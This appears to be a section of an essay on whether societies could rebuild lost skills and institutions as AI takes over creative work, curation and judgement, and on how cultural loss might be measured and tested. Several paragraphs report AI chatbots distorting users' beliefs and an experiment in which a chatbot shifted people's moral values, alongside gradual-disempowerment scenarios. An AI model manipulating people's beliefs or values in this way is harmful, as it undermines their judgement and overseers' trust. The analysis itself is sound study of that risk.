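In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that Soviet physicists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from missing skills.

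"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes that if nuclear weapons design stopped and the last designers died without training successors, a country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it. The paper concedes that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

The United States later had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Around 2000 it decided to refurbish some old warheads and found that it could no longer make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as well as they could, but the product kept failing. They eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern purification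 removed. The original workers hadn't known this, so even perfect notes would have left it out. The engineers succeeded after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in spending.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that making disarmament hard to undo means dismantling a whole network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. Anyone who wanted to restore a lost practice would have to rebuild a similar network.

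### What recovery takes

These cases suggest that people are most likely to recover a capacity if somebody still has it or an outsider can bring it. Usable records help, but they are a poor replacement for a teacher. The Polar Inuit relearned how to build kayaks without any records, while the engineers remaking Fogbank had some records and still needed years.

People also need a motive strong enough to carry them through the early stage, when the old skill is slower and worse than whatever replaced it. Immigrants had such a motive to learn Hebrew because it was useful almost as soon as they could speak it, whereas a Māori speaker who switches to English loses nothing practical. People need time too, and institutions that reward the skill, such as schools that teach it or employers who pay for it. Without such institutions, a craft revived by one enthusiast may disappear when that person dies.

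Four or five striking cases can't establish a general law. Historians also hear more about lost skills that people missed than about those that nobody missed, so these cases may make recovery look more important or more common than it is.

### Which of the five capacities would come back

Channels that AI does not filter would be quickest to restore where they are mainly software. A company could bring back a chronological feed within days, and a parliament could order it to, though users might still follow the accounts that an algorithm had steered them to. A new search engine would take years and a great deal of money, and it could not recover web pages that nobody had saved.

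Independent songwriting should also be able to recover as long as some people keep doing it. People enjoy it, and a beginner needs little more than a cheap guitar. Hand-drawn animation is more fragile because animators learn it over years in paid junior jobs, which studios may stop offering. There is also some evidence that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using a chatbot, so the first new songs might not be very different from the old ones.

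People can revive most of the rules of a deliberative forum from books, because those rules can be written down. Ancient Athens chose many of its officials by lot, and governments now select citizens' assemblies by lottery even though no one passed the practice down to them from Athens, though they did have court juries as a working example. Rebuilding the habit of attending would take longer, because people gain little by attending before others do, and so would rebuilding the willingness to accept a result one dislikes.

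Basic literacy can spread quickly with enough teachers. In 1961 Cuba sent around 100,000 students, along with many other volunteers, to teach adults to read. By its own figures, it cut illiteracy from about 24 per cent to 4 per cent within a year. But three-quarters of Cuban adults could already read, so many people could teach. Learning to weigh the evidence in a long, disputed report takes years of schooling, and if a generation grew up without learning to do it, there would be few teachers left. Of the capacities that depend on skill, critical reading would probably be the slowest to rebuild, because so many people need it.

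Economic leverage would be the hardest capacity for creators to rebuild by themselves, because it depends on how good the substitute for their work is, and they can't change that by practising. A parliament could restore some leverage fairly quickly, for example by taxing synthetic performers or requiring creators' consent before AI is trained on their work. Creators would need political support for such a law, and that may be harder to win once most of them have left the profession.

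### Whether AI can store the skills

AI systems and archives hold more human skill than any earlier society could store, so it may seem that no skill has to be lost for good. The Polar Inuit had nobody to ask how to build a kayak, but someone today could get plans from a chatbot, watch films of experienced builders, and show the chatbot a photograph of the half-finished frame.

AI can preserve some tacit knowledge that a library can't, so the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge doesn't fully settle whether a lost capacity can be rebuilt. Because AI systems learn from examples, they can pick up patterns that nobody has written down as rules, at least where people left enough examples behind. A language model can converse in idiomatic Hebrew although no grammar book explains everything that makes Hebrew idiomatic, and Ben-Yehuda's neighbours could have practised with one. But AI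 can't preserve anything that left no trace in the examples, like the impurity in Fogbank, and much of what a good chairperson does to calm an angry meeting never gets recorded.

Henrich's model gives a rough idea of how much a patient artificial teacher could help. Suppose the teacher reduces α, the typical shortfall in copying nets, from 8 to 6. The 800 Tasmanians would then gain about 1.3 in skill per generation instead of losing 0.7. But in the model, improvement also depends on learners making different mistakes. If they all had the same teacher and their results varied a fifth less, β would fall from 1 to 0.8, and skill would decline again, by about 0.2 per generation. These values are invented, and Henrich didn't design the model for machines, but it suggests that several different teachers would be safer than one excellent teacher.

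Motivation is a bigger difficulty. An AI that could teach someone to write a song could also write the song, so the learner is in a similar position to a Māori speaker surrounded by English. People still learn things that machines do better, and chess is more popular than ever. But they mostly learn them for pleasure or competition, and few people would assess the methods section of a public inquiry for pleasure. The experiments on unaided performance suggest that even willing learners may let AI do the work for them.

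People might also have to learn from the system they want to change. Suppose they came to believe that one company's chatbot had distorted their country's view of its history, and that they had lost the ability to check. If only that chatbot could teach them how to evaluate historical sources, its lessons might have the same blind spots, and the company could alter or withdraw them. This wouldn't matter much for building kayaks, because learners can see whether a kayak leaks, but it matters for history, manners and politics, where they have no such test.

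People could reduce this dependence by keeping copies of AI models that run on their own computers, along with books and recordings held by several independent libraries. A stored model would still work if its maker objected, though it might share the faults of newer ones. The objection therefore largely holds for skills that people want and can check against real-world results. It is much weaker for the judgement needed to evaluate AI, which people would do better to keep using than to rebuild from stored material.

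### How airlines keep pilots flying by hand

Autopilots fly airliners for most of each journey and usually do it very well, but pilots must be able to take over. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots could have held the plane level by hand. Instead, one of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

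In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Since 2019 it has required US airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly manually through emergencies such as a full stall or unreliable airspeed readings. Under an older rule, a pilot who hasn't made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days can't fly for an airline until they have made them up, which they can do in a simulator.

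Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested which skills fade by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' control of the aircraft and their scanning of the instruments were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that practice should include judgement as well as handling. For an editor, that would mean regularly choosing stories without software, not just correcting the wording of stories the software chose.

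Even in aviation, encouraging pilots to fly by hand may not be enough. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots did so. Required simulator sessions are easier to check, and airlines pay for them because they can't legally use a pilot who has missed one. A newspaper has no such regulator, and if it wanted its editors to work without AI one day a week, it would have to pay for the slower work itself.

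## How the capacities depend on one another, and whether a loss would be noticed

Each of the five capacities relies on some of the others, so a society could protect one of them well and still be unable to use it. For example, a newspaper that paid its editors to work without AI one day a week might preserve their judgement. But it would gain little if most readers couldn't tell careful editing from careless, or if they got their answers from a search page before they reached the paper.

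### Two chains of loss

When creators lose income, people can find it harder to ask for something different. If studios stop offering junior jobs in hand-drawn animation, some years later there will be fewer trained animators and fewer hand-drawn films. Parents who dislike AI-made cartoons will still be able to meet and complain about them, but they will have few examples to show a broadcaster of what they want instead.

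A craft can begin to lose skilled people before anyone in it earns less. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for a task they expect AI to take over, and people stop choosing to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. An eighteen-year-old who expects AI to draw most cartoons by the time she is thirty has good reason to study something else, even if animators are well paid today. Good pay among working creators is therefore poor evidence that a craft is safe.

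Another chain of losses starts with reading. If few people can follow a long report, a meeting about it will mostly cover what the summary mentioned. People who have never found anything missing from a summary see little reason to demand the original, so politicians hear few complaints when a search page drops its links or an archive loses its newspapers. As originals become harder to reach, people get less practice reading them, and even fewer can follow a long report.

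Researchers have evidence about some of the links, such as the fall in reading scores, but nobody has followed either chain from end to end. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Sahoo imagines a much larger chain, in which human influence over the economy, politics and culture decays together because each loss speeds up the others. The scenario runs to about 2049 and leaves out the way a threat can strengthen a capacity. The prospect of AI scripts helped push Hollywood's writers to strike, and OpenAI's results started the liveliest argument mathematicians had had about their field in years. But people fight back most readily when a loss is sudden. Two hundred animators laid off in one week would probably protest, but if the same number of teenagers never applied to animation school, they would not even know about each other.

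### Which capacities can replace others

In the Soviet Union, the state controlled the presses and the broadcasters, but readers who wanted banned books badly enough made up for this by typing them out with carbon paper and passing the copies to friends. An open library, by contrast, can't make up for a shortage of people able to read what is in it.

A forum can partly make up for weak reading among its members. If three people in a group of twenty have read the report closely, the rest can question them instead of reading it themselves, though they still have to judge which of the three to believe. Foreign works can stand in for domestic ones, so a small country with no animators left could import films, as long as other countries hadn't lost theirs to the same AI systems. Creators' leverage is the easiest of the five to replace, because a parliament can often do by law what a strike would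 have done.

Judgement is the hardest of the five capacities to replace. People need it to choose among alternatives, to follow an argument in a meeting and to know which channels are worth defending, so a country where people have weak judgement would get less out of each of the other four.

Substitution also has a drawback that Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. If the state protects people from harmful changes in culture, it gains power over what they can say and hear. If voters gain more power over the state to prevent this, whatever has shaped the voters has more influence over the state. Similarly, a country that relied on its parliament to protect creators' bargaining power and keep feeds open could lose both protections in a single election.

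### Why a loss might hide itself

People notice when they can't find work and can usually tell when their votes have stopped counting, but *Memetic Capture* argues that cultural loss is "self-concealing". Culture forms what people want and admire, so after a gradual change they may want what they now get and never feel that they have lost anything. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations can't be relied on to catch such a loss, so he wants citizens' assemblies to set rules in advance.

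*Who's in Charge?* offers a little evidence from 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. In about 50 cases, users had come to believe something false, such as that the police were watching them, and most showed no regret after acting on it. In about 50 others, users had sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot wrote, and many regretted it immediately. Such cases were very rare, but the difference may arise because people soon learn from an angry reply that a message was a mistake, whereas a false belief can go on seeming true. The researchers found no users whose values the chatbot had distorted, but they could only have found people who realised it and said so in the same conversation.

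Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to shift people's values. They had 53 young adults rate the immorality of acts, such as promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that argued for leniency on acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the averages were 7.0 and 4.7. Ratings hardly changed for acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms.

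High ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise when people answer a second time, whatever happens in between. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Their evidence that people didn't notice the influence is weaker. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which is only indirect evidence about whether they noticed their own views changing.

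### Sour grapes and missing sharks

Philosophers have long worried about people who are content with too little. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, so he would not say that being kept from them harms him. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, calls wants that form this way adaptive preferences, and asks why a society should judge its arrangements by what people want if people adjust their wants to what they can get.

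The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. In a passage that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he says a hungry and ill person may report being happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen (2002), in *Health*, contrasts patients' own view of their condition with what doctors observe. He pointed out that people in the Indian state of Kerala reported more illness than people in Bihar, although they lived much longer. Life expectancy gave him a way to check these reports, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a country's stories have got worse.

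Robeyns also warns against seeing adaptive preferences everywhere. She draws on the philosopher Serene Khader, who points out that outsiders may blame people's psychology when the real obstacle is a lack of options, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar setting. On Khader's definition, a preference is adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and would not have arisen in better ones. A taste for AI-made stories might well fail to meet even the first condition.

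People who have never known an alternative may not know that they lack it. This resembles what the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in 1995 as shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation treats the conditions it grew up with as normal. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* gives an example from the Brazilian coast. Of the older fishermen who work with beach nets, 73 per cent recognised that one species of shark had been overfished, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there.

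*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages see their environment. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way, 55 showed older people remembering better conditions or noticing more change. Older people may misremember the past, and all the studies compared age groups at one moment instead of following people through life. But most of the places had actually deteriorated, so false memories are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

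### A generation content with AI stories

Imagine a girl called Mara, born in 2030, whose phone generates a new story for her every evening. The stories suit her mood, and she can change an ending she doesn't like. By 25 she has never finished a novel that somebody wrote for strangers, and neither have most of her friends. They are happy with their stories. When her grandmother lends her a favourite novel, Mara finds it slow and gives it back.

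Perhaps the phone has narrowed what Mara can enjoy. Or perhaps her stories give her more than novels gave her grandmother, and she has no more reason to miss novels than most people today have to miss hearing epics recited. Her contentment fits either explanation, so we can't tell from it which is right.

That is a problem for the claim that cultural loss conceals itself. If protests count as evidence of harm and contentment counts as evidence of capture, no observation could count against the claim. It would also let a critic dismiss any taste he disliked as the product of manipulation, without giving him any reason to think his own tastes are freer. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures, but this doesn't show that anyone has captured the people who hold it.

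Many people are also objecting to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it, so their growing use of AI does not mean they approve of it.

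Many of these worries concern jobs and safety, but some concern culture. Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more Americans expected AI to erode people's abilities to think creatively and form meaningful relationships than expected it to improve these abilities. Adults under 30 expressed more concern than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, and Pew Research Center (2026) describes younger adults as deeply sceptical too. A simple account of shifting baselines would instead predict that young people are more relaxed about these changes.

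So people living through the change can notice it. But even the youngest people polled were already in their teens when chatbots became common, so the polls don't rule out that people who have known only AI-made culture will be less likely to object to it. The polls also show that noticing isn't enough. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his work to AI, told the pollsters' reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

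### Telling capture from a change people would endorse

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that if an AI system can change what people want, their clicks and purchases are no longer enough to show that the system is good for them. The more it can shape their wants, the more we need other evidence, such as independent measures of well-being and whether people still endorse their choices on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* supports this caution with its finding that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

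One test is to tell people how they came by a preference and see whether they keep it. Teng and colleagues' experiment could be extended by telling participants what the chatbot had been trying to do and asking which of their ratings they now stood by. If most people kept the new rating after hearing the case against it, it would be hard to justify describing the change as capture. If most went back to the old one, that would be evidence that the chatbot had moved them in a way they didn't accept.

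Another test is to have people live with the alternative. John Stuart Mill thought that people who knew two pleasures well were the best judges of which was better. People can need months to acquire a taste, so Mara's evening with her grandmother's novel was too short. A fairer trial would have people raised on AI stories and people raised on novels each spend six months with the other kind. If both groups ended up preferring novels, Mara's contentment would seem to come from never having had the choice. If both preferred AI stories, people would seem to endorse the change. If each group still preferred what it grew up with, the trial would show the strength of habit but wouldn't settle the question.

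Such a trial needs people who grew up without AI stories, and they will become scarce. Researchers could record now what readers enjoy and why, so that later studies have a baseline.

### An index of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for cultural disempowerment by measuring, for example, how much widely consumed content is made mainly by people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. They would also test how well AI systems can move people emotionally or invent new ideologies. They leave open where the dangerous thresholds lie and how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

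*Memetic Capture* turns similar measures into a single number, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Production is the share of attention that goes to works AI did not generate.
- Selection is the share of curation that somebody oversees with the authority to overrule the algorithm, and does overrule it reasonably often. Channels with more reach count for more.
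- Participation is the share of their social time that people spend with other people and not with AI.
- Diversity is the variety of AI-made works divided by the variety of human-made ones, with a maximum of 1.

The index is a weighted sum of these scores:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The weights add up to 1, and Sahoo's assemblies would set them. With equal weights, each is 0.25 and the index is the average.

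Suppose a country scores 0.9 for production, participation and diversity but only 0.1 for selection. People make most of the works and spend their time with each other, but software that nobody oversees chooses nearly everything they see. Its average is 0.7, the same as that of a country that scores 0.7 on all four. People in the second country could get an unpopular idea in front of an audience, which might be almost impossible in the first.

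The lowest score separates the two countries clearly, but it is the same for a country with three scores of 0.1 as for a country with only one, although the first has far less to rebuild with. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, falls between the two methods.

| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
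| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.1 |

A formula for combining the four scores can't settle how far a strong score makes up for a weak one, because that depends on which capacities can replace others. A government would do better to publish all four scores than to argue about the formula.

Besides using the average, Sahoo requires regulators to investigate if any single score falls by more than a set amount within a year, and requires AI systems to keep the diversity score above a floor. But if the limit were five percentage points a year, the selection score could fall by four points annually, from 0.9 to 0.1 in twenty years, without triggering an investigation. Sahoo also provides for fixed warning levels, which would catch a slow decline if the assemblies set them high enough. The diversity score can rise even as the culture becomes much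 less varied. If human works have a variety of 4 and AI works a variety of 3, the score is 0.75, but if both drop to 2, it rises to 1. Sahoo recognises that regulators would have to adjust the floor if human culture itself became narrower.

### Present activity and the ability to change course

The main problem with all four scores is that they describe only what is happening now, and better arithmetic wouldn't fix that. An index of human flying would give an airline a score near zero even if every pilot could safely take over from the autopilot. Likewise, a country might get most of its songs from AI while its schools teach every child an instrument and its radio stations could switch to human musicians within a month. People in another country might write all their own songs because AI music is banned there, yet have no way to change a style that the country's only broadcaster insists on.

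*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for humanity as a whole. Low human influence at a given moment counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it.

A measure of power can also overstate it by counting good luck. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticises a well-known measure because someone who receives rewards whatever they do can score highly without controlling what happens. People whose AI happens to serve them well are in a similar position. They would discover how much control they had only when they wanted something the system didn't offer.

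### Testing the ability directly

Testing people without AI is the simplest way to find out what they can still do. The experiments that took AI away mostly did so for minutes, and on volunteers. A statistics office could give a representative sample of adults a disputed claim and the documents behind it, and ask them to judge the claim without AI. If it repeated the test every few years, it could see whether the ability was shrinking, and in which groups. It would learn more by comparing the results with the standard the task requires than with the results of people using AI, who will nearly always do better.

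Institutions need a different test, because a radio station can employ capable people and still not know how to run a schedule without its software. Volunteer stations could draw lots to decide which ones turn the software off for two months. A week would be too short, because staff could prepare everything beforehand. The test would mainly measure how long the stations took to produce acceptable programmes, and whether they took longer when they tried again three years later. As on X, though, switching the software off might not undo its earlier effects.

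The most direct test of revisability is to time a community as it changes a norm it has come to reject. Suppose the members of a website for amateur fiction decide they don't want AI summaries above their stories. Researchers could record when the first complaints appeared, when members agreed on an alternative and when the summaries disappeared. If members agreed within six weeks and then waited two years for the company that owns the site to act, they would know that they lacked leverage, not judgement, which they could not have learned from an index. Comparing many cases of similar difficulty would show whether communities that rely more on AI take longer to change, and at which step they get stuck.

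People cannot choose when to reject a norm that nobody has questioned. To find such norms, a community could ask people who grew up with different AI systems, or before there were any, what seems odd to them about the way it lives. Similarly, the beginners on the Brazilian coast could have found out about the shark by asking the older fishermen.
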